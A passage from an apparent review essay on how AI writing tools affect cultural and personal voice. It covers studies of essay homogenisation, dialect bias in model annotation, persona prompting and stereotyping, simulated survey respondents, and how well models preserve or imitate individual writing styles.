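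The researchers compared essays on the same topic by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Similarity rose within each country when people used the model (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). Similarity between Indian and American essays rose more, from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). The reported statistical significance is overstated because the test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people.

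Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths. With one common embedding model, the comments' average similarity was 0.45 at 10 words and 0.61 at 150. Length probably doesn't explain Agarwal and colleagues' result, since they report that all four groups wrote essays of similar length.

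Using the model moved Indians' essays toward unaided American essays (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' essays toward unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). The difference is small, and Indians' greater use of the model's suggestions may explain part of it.

The emails are better evidence about style, because they don't involve naming a national dish or a film star. A program trained to identify the writer's country from the email was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI and 60.0% for those written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so most of the signal was gone. Corrected grammar doesn't explain this well, since the model reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups. One measurable change was that, with the model's help, Indian writers' essays no longer repeated words more than American writers' essays did.

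The loss of cultural detail is easiest to see in the essays. One person writing unaided about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An essay written with AI suggestions mentioned oil lamps and fireworks, but the model's phrases about family gatherings and joyous celebrations would suit almost any holiday. An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how often such details disappeared.

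There is less evidence that the model changed people's preferences. Indian writers chose sushi in three assisted essays and no unaided ones, but they chose Christmas in nearly the same share of each (5 of 36 against 3 of 24).

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) looked for a similar loss in several national varieties of English. Open models removed 71.5% of the expressions on its list that are used to manage politeness and rank. For example, an Indian professional might write "Kindly revert back" to sound formal and earnest to a superior, and changing it to "Please respond" loses that tone. The list contained only 108 expressions, and the study didn't test commercial models.

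### A test in two languages with newer models

An experiment with models newer than GPT-4o found that people still adopt the style of an AI draft. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could edit a draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers had produced these drafts using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

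When writing alone, Japanese participants used more apologies, polite requests and similar markers than Americans did. The direct draft reduced Japanese participants' use of these markers by 3.70 per 100 words, and the indirect draft increased Americans' use by 4.90. A draft closer to a group's own habits changed that group's use of them by about half a marker or less.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive. This is almost inevitable, because on average 87 to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who keep nearly all of a draft end up with its style, and the change is largest when that style is furthest from their own. It is more surprising that they kept so much, even when this meant Americans apologized repeatedly to their boss, though the boss being fictional makes it less so.

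The researchers also picked the drafts for their strong contrast, so an ordinary assistant might cause smaller shifts. All three models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, which should give Japanese users some protection from these shifts. When an Indian user writes in English, the language of the prompt doesn't give the model a similar clue.

The analysis covers only people who requested both drafts, as 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans did. Some who requested neither said their own words felt more genuine.

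### How models judge the dialect they read

Models also read people's writing, for instance when they screen job applications or label posts for researchers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both SAE and AAE with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts, and the table shows how the share of yes answers changed when the text was in AAE.

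| Question | Change in yes answers (percentage points) | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The result for professional tone is the easiest to defend, because many employers expect standard English and a model's ratings may reflect that convention. But the convention can't explain why the same message is rated as angrier in AAE. Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by systematically applying a list of known dialect features, so they may be denser in them than most real writing, and 35 pairs is a small sample. Still, models from nine organisations gave similar results, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

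Names had much smaller effects than dialect. In a second experiment, Törnberg inserted different first names into 211 short biographies. Names associated with Black Americans reduced yes answers about self-discipline by 6.0 points but raised yes answers about hireability by 3.1. He suggests that developers have corrected for bias against names in hiring, which outsiders can easily test, but have overlooked dialect. A check that only swapped names would find the small advantage in hireability and miss a penalty for dialect about ten times as large.

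The same bias may influence how models learn to write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier research which found that the reward models used in preference tuning give higher scores to answers in SAE. A model trained on those scores would learn to avoid AAE even if no developer intended it.

### The case for standard English

Törnberg's results also give writers a practical reason to let a model standardise their English. If software screens a job application, the SAE version will probably do better. Several of Basoah's participants already used writing tools to sound more professional at work, and one said corrections had helped her parents, whose first language isn't English, deal with business suppliers.

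Human readers penalise non-standard English too. *Style over Substance?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who found preliminary evidence that people rate the same scientific content lower when the English doesn't look native. The experiment covered only abstracts. Another study, of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*, found lower acceptance rates for papers from non-English-speaking countries after allowing for other differences. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of language, because reviewers may also have reacted to the country.

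Second-language writers seem to be using AI to help with their writing. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, scientific writing moved toward longer words and simpler sentences. Papers by Chinese authors at Chinese institutions changed more than papers by British and American authors. When the researchers had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts by Chinese authors from 2020, it produced the same kind of change.

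Polishing moved British and American abstracts in the same direction but left much of the difference between the groups, so in this case the writing mostly shifted rather than converged. The abstracts didn't clearly become easier to read, because their sentences were simpler but their vocabulary was denser. Lin and colleagues warn that scientific prose may be moving further from the public's language.

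They also compared changes in scholars' writing with changes in how many papers they published, and concluded that models help people outside English-speaking countries meet publishers' language requirements. This is only a correlation, and scholars who adopted a model may also have saved time on other work. The time saving is well supported, because Agarwal's Indian participants finished their essays 35% faster with suggestions. Nobody in these studies directly tested whether reviewers treat second-language writers more fairly by sending them the same manuscript before and after a model had polished it.

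The case for standard English is strongest when a stranger will judge the writer and the wording matters less than the content, as in a grant application. It is weakest in a memoir or a message to a friend, where readers want to hear the person. The case also depends on whether the writer made a mistake or a choice. A Chinese chemist who accidentally leaves out "the" will usually welcome the correction, but correcting "Imma" would override a deliberate choice.

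Writers can make this choice only if they notice the change and can refuse it. Agarwal's participants could reject a suggestion, but they couldn't tell the model to stop writing as if they were American. The switch that many of Sandoval's participants wanted would help someone who uses AAE with friends and SAE at work. It would be less useful to a memoirist who narrates in standard English and writes her grandmother's dialogue in AAE, because she needs a model that can correct one sentence and leave the next alone.

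## What happens when a model writes as a member of a group

Users can also ask a model to write as a member of a group, with an instruction such as "You are a Black woman" or "You have low vision". Researchers call this persona prompting. It lets a pollster question a thousand simulated voters for the price of some computing time, or a designer consult a simulated blind user when no real one is available. Companies also use personas as characters. In 2023 Meta introduced Liv, an AI profile on Instagram and Facebook that called itself a "proud Black queer momma of two". *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken, and that critics called it a caricature of Black culture. Meta shut down its AI profiles after they went viral in 2025.

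### Insiders, outsiders and models

A model given a persona could sound like members of the group or like other people's idea of them. To find out which, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected two sets of human answers to open-ended questions for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Insiders answered as themselves, while outsiders answered as members of a group they didn't belong to, such as a white person writing as a Black person. They then told four models to answer "from the perspective of" someone with a given identity living in America.

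The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, with 100 answers from each source for each identity. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, all tested in summer 2023 and since replaced. The researchers deleted explicit identity words, then measured similarity in six ways, including shared wording, distance between embeddings, and where each answer fell on a five-point scale. Applying six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons for one question and 48 for two. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the insiders'.

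| Identity | "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers for women and Generation Z were also closer to the outsiders' in just over half of the comparisons. The persona made little difference when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

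Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to web text. People rarely state their race or eyesight when they write online, so when the phrase "person with impaired vision" appears, someone else may well have written it. A model given that label therefore draws more on text about the group than on text by the group. GPT-4, for example, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" when it answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision. The result for white people also fits this explanation, because white Americans rarely mention their own race and other people may mention it more often. The explanation remains a hypothesis, since the study compared answers and didn't trace them to training text.

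People also use stereotypes when they write as members of another group. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Black and white Americans described themselves, both as they were and as if they belonged to the other race. The white participants' descriptions of themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes.

The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did, on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One non-binary participant wrote, "It's a bit complicated," and explained that they used both "he" and "they".

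Wang and colleagues blame this narrowing on training that rewards likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose 70% of a group's writing expresses one view and 30% another. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.39. Training to reduce this penalty therefore discourages ignoring the minority view.

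Assistant training is a more likely cause, because it narrows models' answers even without a persona. The persona's label could also contribute. If text about non-binary people keeps returning to pronouns, a model could match that text perfectly and still give less varied answers than non-binary people do. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

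### Rewording the persona

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether different wording would help. They gave five open models nine types of prompt for 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts identified the group in plain words ("a Hispanic woman"), as form entries ("a person of gender 'female'") or by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Each version appeared in an instruction to be the person, an instruction to think of the person, and a short interview in which the persona had already answered questions about identity.

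The models wrote 100 self-descriptions for each prompt, and the researchers looked for marked words, as *VisBias* did with descriptions of photographs. These are some of the most frequent:

| Persona | Marked words |
|---|---|
| Asian woman | petite, delicate, heritage |
| Black man | resilience, strength, community |
| Hispanic man | family, salsa, proud |
| Middle Eastern man | hospitality, faith, ancient |
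| White man | computer, beer, honesty |
| White non-binary person | gender, identity, pronouns |

Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least varied self-descriptions, and male personas were near the opposite extreme. Hispanic personas answered English prompts in Spanish in up to 10.5% of their texts, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

Surnames and the interview format reduced marked words in all five models and usually made the self-descriptions more varied. But the self-descriptions may not have been better. The study had no human self-descriptions for comparison, and a surname could reduce stereotypes simply because the model doesn't connect it with the intended identity. For example, some surnames common among Black Americans produced French characters, including a history enthusiast from Paris.

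Survey questions allow a firmer test because real answers exist for each group. Lutz and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from the real ones, on a scale where random answers scored 0.25. With the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the interview format reduced the distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated race and gender. When the prompt used surnames instead, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. Two of the largest models did worse than random answers. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, usually gave almost all its probability to a single answer, although no real group is that uniform in its answers.

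*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the self-portraits of 1,512 model-written personas with people's own responses. The models emphasised race more than people did and used more culturally coded language. Their sentences were elaborate, but the stories they told were simpler.

A group label can also change a character's temperament. *Stereotypically Yours* gave 300 personas questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. All three models tested made Asian men more submissive than otherwise identical white men. The results for aggression varied by model. Ministral 14B's Indigenous men scored 32.5 points higher than its white men on a scale from 29 to 145, while GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. The same requested character could therefore behave differently on two companion apps if the apps use different models. Some of the 12 companion-app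 users interviewed for the paper disliked overt references to race but still expected culturally distinctive answers, and a label does little to help a model meet both wishes.

### One person with several identities

Suppose a survey asks whether the police treat Black people unfairly, and 50% of all Americans say yes, along with 80% of Black Americans and 25% of Republicans (these figures are invented). The share is 30 points above the national figure among Black Americans and 25 points below it among Republicans. If these differences add up, 55% of Black Republicans should say yes (50 + 30 − 25). A simulation of Black Republicans that ignored their race would give 25%.

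In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) found that this kind of addition describes real groups well, but that models don't combine identities this way. They used 15 Pew Research Center surveys and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main test, a model divided 1,000 imagined people with given traits among the possible answers to a question. The full study produced about 21 million simulated results.

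The models' errors showed which traits they had used. For example, a model might exaggerate one answer for Black people and another for Republicans. If it used both traits when answering as a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the two sets of errors added together. But in 75 to 82% of cases, the errors for one trait alone were a closer match. Because of random noise, this would happen about 40% of the time even if a model combined traits perfectly, and about 84% of the time if it always dropped one. GPT-4o mini's rate of 78.4% was therefore close to that of a model using one trait at a time. When given three traits, the models behaved as if they had used at most two in at least 90% of cases.

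The trait that models kept was the one with more influence on real opinion only 53 to 58% of the time, compared with 50 to 52% by chance. They kept gender too often and race and religion too rarely, although race and religion shifted real answers most. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to drop minority identities such as Black, Jewish or atheist. When party and race conflicted, its answers followed party 73% of the time, so its Denise would usually answer like a typical Republican.

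Telling models to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, didn't help. In the two model families where the researchers could compare versions, the base models already neglected race, so assistant training didn't create the problem.

The models also misjudged single groups, so combining traits properly wouldn't by itself make the simulations accurate. For pairs of traits, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real results. Adding the model's own single-group answers didn't reduce that error, but adding the real ones reduced it to about 6%. A pollster with those real figures could estimate the views of people like Denise by simple arithmetic, without a model.

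These results could be compatible with the self-descriptions, in which race was prominent, despite the apparent conflict. The tasks and most of the models were different, and even one persona could show both patterns. A simulated Denise might write at length about her heritage and resilience, then answer a question about the police as any Republican would.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found more disagreement within simulated groups than within real ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found less variety. The difference probably comes from the method. Wang and colleagues collected answers one at a time, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos, in their main test, asked for a whole distribution of answers, much as Verbalized Sampling does.

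### Telling a model that it has low vision

Some personas call for a different experience of the world as well as different opinions. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could imitate poor eyesight. Four sighted people and 14 models named the objects in photographs at eight levels of blur. Each model also saw the clear photographs with a persona stating the eyesight that matched the blur.

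Blurring the photographs reduced every model's accuracy, and in seven models it did so by as much as in people. Giving the models a persona with poor eyesight had no effect on any of them. People were guessing at the strongest level of blur, but models told that they had equally poor eyesight still named 84 to 98% of the objects correctly. Inside three open models, the persona left the information about the object intact.

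Those comparisons used sighted people, so Chen also compared seven models with published results from 56 readers with low vision. Each persona included a reader's diagnosis, sensitivity to contrast, and the smallest letters the reader could identify on an eye chart. The model then had to copy sentences as the print size given in the prompt became smaller. People with damage to the centre of the retina can often identify single letters at a size at which they cannot read sentences.

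The three commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, mostly stopped reading at the letter size in the prompt. None predicted the readers' limits better than a rule that copied that number, and the rule was wrong by about one and a half lines of the chart. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts the models were given could partly predict which readers would do worse than their letter score suggested, but the models couldn't do so reliably.

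Chen's personas for subtitle viewers also did not reproduce a difference between groups. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of subtitles to three, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. Every persona preferred two lines. A broadcaster relying on the personas would have been right about the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers by chance, and wrong about roughly half of the hearing viewers.

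### Names, life stories and interviews

Defenders of persona prompting can reply that these tests gave the models too little information, since nobody could portray Denise well from two words. The smallest improvement is to replace the label with a name. Wang and colleagues found that names such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black insiders than the label "Black man" did, though a gap remained. Names helped less for white men and women, and no surname identifies a person as non-binary or blind.

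Life stories give a model more detail about the person it is writing as. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had base models answer the request "Tell me about yourself", then used the resulting stories as personas. This improved the match with real survey answers by up to 18% over earlier methods, but the stories were still fiction written by a model. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, also uses this approach.

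Invented detail can make a simulation worse. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with people's age, sex, race and state from census data and had models add other personal details. The more the models added, the further the results drifted from reality, until in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election every state voted Democratic. The personas also came to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. It may matter that Li's models had to invent a life to fit a demographic label, whereas Moon's could generate any life story and the researchers worked out the narrator's demographics afterwards.

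The best evidence for the reply comes from real people's accounts. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interviews.

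| Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographic labels were hardly more accurate than those given no information about the person. Using the interview closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of label-based simulations and people's own consistency. Adding survey answers also made the simulations agree more with the individual than with a demographic stereotype, though the simulated answers were still less varied than people's. None of this information improved predictions of how people would behave in games with real money.

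A large counter-example shows that these gains have limits. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested it in 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. Its accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.746 using demographics alone. The extra answers helped it rank people, but the average correlation between its answers and their real ones was still only about 0.20. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

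The two studies scored accuracy differently, but the difference in their questions probably matters more. Participants in Park's interviews directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten others. Personal information helps most when it is relevant to what the model is predicting. Chen's subtitle test supports this, because models predicted a viewer's choices better after seeing ten of that viewer's earlier choices, and did just as well without the persona.

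Even a good prediction of someone's opinions doesn't capture their voice. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the gain came almost entirely from what people had said rather than their wording. Samples of a person's own writing may be better evidence of voice.

A group label can draw out what a model has learned about that group, such as common experiences, familiar arguments and obstacles that a designer might overlook. Asking for that knowledge directly may work better than asking the model to write as a member of the group. When Chen had the three commercial models estimate how people with poor eyesight would do on the blurred photographs, their estimates captured 80 to 98% of the real loss in accuracy, although the same models had shown no loss when role-playing those people. A museum could use such estimates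 to decide what to test with blind visitors, but it would still need to run the tests to find out whether a description works. A novelist writing Denise could get a list of issues on which Black Republicans disagree, but would have to decide where Denise stands and how she talks about it.

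## Whether prompts and writing samples preserve a voice

A group label gives a model very little information about a writer, but writers can provide more themselves. The simplest method is to ask the model to keep their voice, which it must then infer from the draft. A few samples of earlier writing give it more to imitate, and training it on everything the writer has published gives it the most.

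### Asking a model to keep the voice

In March 2026, van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives averaging 244 words. The stories came from a research collection that includes Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, for 2,700 rewrites in all:

- "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
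- "Please rewrite the following story."
- "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."

He compared each rewrite with its original on 13 markers of style. Under the first prompt, all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Words became longer, vocabulary became more varied, and function words became rarer.

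The table shows the average effect size (Cohen's d) across the 13 markers, ignoring whether each one rose or fell.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Removing the word "improve" made little difference, so the models weren't changing the style only because they were asked for better writing. Asking them to preserve the voice reduced the average effect by 32%, to 0.76, which is still close to what researchers call large. These averages combine paired and unpaired effect sizes, so their absolute level is hard to interpret, but the drop is more reliable because every column uses the same combination.

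The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Even when told only to improve the stories, GPT-5.4 changed them less than the other two models did when told to preserve the voice.

The voice prompt preserved some features much better than others. It reduced the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the effects on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Vocabulary diversity still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the plain prompt. Contractions returned almost to their original level on average, though GPT-5.4 and Claude used a few more than the originals.

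Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt limits what a model adds better than it protects what the model would remove. Contractions are an exception. Emotion words may have recovered well because the prompt mentioned "emotional tone". If so, a prompt to keep every "I" might also protect first-person pronouns, but he didn't test one.

The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. Narrators spent less time on what they did and saw, and more on what they later made of it. These are the effect sizes for five features of this kind, averaged across the models:

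| Feature | Example | Improve | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | she *walked* in | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person pronoun with an action verb | *I saw* | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Causal connectives | *because* | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Hindsight phrases | *looking back* | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Abstract nouns | *realization* | +0.58 | +0.14 |

With the voice prompt, the stories kept nearly all their events, but narrators still gave fewer explicit reasons and offered more hindsight than in the originals. The polished version of the biscuit memoir, an invented example, also adds hindsight with the line "Looking back, I suspect that she knew all along."

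One of van Nuenen's examples shows how badly the instruction can fail, although he picked it because the changes were large. A writer noticed that a stranger in an online group had changed their name to "disgusting trash". The writer was worried, explaining that "I genuinely love to keep everyone around me happy, including strangers", and sent a message. Told to preserve this voice, Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted", gave the narrator a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing okay, and added "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." The original narrator is cheerful and direct, and ends the passage with an exclamation mark, while Claude's is solemn and literary. Claude seems to have taken "voice" to mean expressive writing in general.

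The voice prompt reduced the shift in average style but did not stop the stories from becoming more alike. Van Nuenen measured how widely the stories were spread across 58 features of style. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the loss of spread was about the same under the plain and voice prompts (d = 0.22 under both for GPT-5.4, and 0.22 and 0.25 for Gemini). For Claude, the loss was larger under the voice prompt (d = 0.65) than under the plain one (d = 0.36).

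He also tested whether a program could match each rewrite made with the plain "improve" prompt to its original among all 300 stories. The program matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. These rates are low, but the test can't show how much of the difficulty came from the rewriting, because the texts are short and there was no second, unedited story by each writer.

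The study tested only one short instruction for preserving voice, and that instruction contradicts itself, because a model can't improve a plain, chatty style and also leave it alone. People who ask only for corrected grammar would probably lose less of their voice, as the students with essays on self-driving cars did. Van Nuenen chose the markers in advance, so they may miss whatever makes a particular narrator recognisable, and no readers judged the results. The models also saw nothing else by the same writer.

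### Giving the model a few samples

In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested whether writing samples help a model imitate ordinary people. They used writing by 400 journalists, office workers, forum users and bloggers. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, then asked them to write a text with the same content as the sixth in that person's style.

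One kind of program decided whether the imitation and the real sixth text had the same author, and another listed the five most likely authors from everyone in that collection. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without the samples.

| Kind of writing | Judged same author, no samples | Judged same author, five samples | Author in top five, no samples | Author in top five, five samples | Author in top five, real texts |
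|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Work emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The model imitated news writing nearly as well without samples as with them, so the samples explain little of why its imitations look excellent. Wang and colleagues think this is because each journalist covers particular subjects, so the summary alone is a strong clue to the author. House style and editing probably contribute too, because they remove some of a reporter's personal habits and leave prose that may be close to a model's default.

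Samples helped most with emails, where they doubled the chance that the real author appeared in the top five. People at work tend to repeat greetings, sign-offs and stock phrases, and five emails may be enough to show them. Blogs and forum posts follow fewer conventions. Their writers differ in jokes, digressions and punctuation, and one person's posts may vary a lot, so five posts reveal less about how the next will sound. But each collection contains different people, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the kind of writing from the effect of who wrote it.

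Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. Averaged over three models, the share of texts with the real author in the top five fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blog posts. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a person's range.

Giving the model the first 50 or so words of the real text made its continuation more likely to pass as human with GPTZero, an AI-text detector. The share of blog continuations that passed rose from 9% to 22%. The opening words didn't reliably make the continuation easier to attribute to the right person.

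These models are now old, but *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* found similar trouble in six newer ones available in January 2026. Each model received three reviews by one Amazon customer and tried to imitate that customer's style in a review of a different kind of product. The test used the 100 customers whose reviews were most consistent in style, which should have made the task easier. An imitation counted as successful if the style embedding LUAR placed it as close to the samples as it usually places two texts by the same person.

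| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did better largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". When the researchers compared each customer's own reviews with one another, they found only 58 exact matches. A longer prompt that described which stylistic features to imitate and forbade copying still produced 690 copied sentences. The longer prompt raised Gemini's success rate from 29% to 36% but hardly helped the other models.

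Copying sentences from a writer's earlier reviews is a poor way to imitate their style, because a sentence about one purchase may be false of another. But some repetition is part of a writer's style, and an assistant that never repeats a favourite phrase misses it. The customers reused their favourite phrases from one review to the next, and most of the models did so less often.

Five of the six models were best at imitating customers whose own samples were most alike. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Someone who writes consistently may therefore get better results than someone with a striking but changeable style.

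Samples can make a model's imitations of different people distinct from each other without bringing them close to the people. Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, had Qwen 3, a mid-sized open model, write posts in the style of 50 bloggers. He then measured similarity with LUAR:

| Texts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
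| A blogger and an imitation based on five samples | 0.508 |
| A blogger and a post written without samples | 0.484 |

Giving the model five samples of a blogger's writing closed only about 9% of the gap between its ordinary writing and the blogger's. Even with samples, the imitations were less like the blogger's writing than another blogger's posts were. Yet LUAR could usually match imitations of the same blogger to each other without other text, so the samples did change the writing.

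The changes fell within a narrow range. Imitations of different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, higher than that of real posts by one person. People using this model with their own samples would therefore still sound more like each other than one person's posts normally sound like one another. LUAR was trained on people's Reddit posts and may exaggerate how similar machine-written texts are, and larger models might cover a wider range. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that personalised output is varied.

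Samples also need to be in the writer's own voice. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 people judged whether a model's reply or the real one sounded more like the speaker in a Twitter conversation. They were fairly evenly divided when the model had seen the original conversation, but strongly favoured the real reply when the model had seen only a paraphrase without the informal wording. The test was very small, but the result is easy to explain because the model had no other source for the speaker's informal habits. Someone who supplies old emails that an assistant has polished is giving the model its own style to copy.

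### Style profiles and personal-style settings

Writers can also give a model a description of their style, or have a model write one from their samples. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, tested a method that uses both samples and a description:

1. The model reads four texts by one person and fills in a profile with 28 headings, such as hedging, punctuation and typical openings. It must quote evidence for each pattern and list habits to avoid.
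2. It writes a draft from the samples, without using the profile.
3. It revises the draft to fit the profile and scores the result on five aspects of style.
4. It revises again, concentrating on the lowest scores.

The method was tested with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, on research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Compared with a basic prompt containing the same samples, it increased the overlap in wording with the person's own writing by 10.2% on average. A model acting as judge also rated the style 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. No people rated the texts, so it isn't clear whether readers would notice the improvement.

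The profile helped only when added to the samples. When the models wrote from the profile alone, overlap was worse in all 27 comparisons. A much simpler method came close to the full one. It used a single request telling the model to study the samples' habits, write a draft, and check it against the samples before answering. This is probably the study's most practical advice for someone using an ordinary chatbot.

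Patel and colleagues also found that relevant samples worked better than random ones every time, which seems to contradict what Wang's team found about samples on one topic. The results probably differ because the teams used different measures. Patel's team measured overlap in wording, which increases when a model uses the right words for a subject, and samples about that subject supply those words. Wang's team used programs to try to identify the author. A writer choosing samples may therefore want some that match the subject and others that don't.

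A profile can also turn a tendency into a rule. One scientist's samples were impersonal, so the profile ruled out the first person, but the scientist's next abstract used "we propose" and "we derive". A reviewer left out the fractional star rating that their profile listed as a trademark. A model that followed either profile closely would have been more consistent than the writer.

Sawant found a stronger sign of this exaggeration. He had one model list five traits of each blogger's style and check new posts for them. Imitations written from a profile showed 54% of the traits on average, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts. But a model wrote both the profile and the list by picking out the features that stood out most, so the test partly measured how well the imitation followed the profile. A model's judgement that a text matches someone's voice is weak evidence when a model also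 wrote the description of that voice. By LUAR's measure, the profile did no better than samples.

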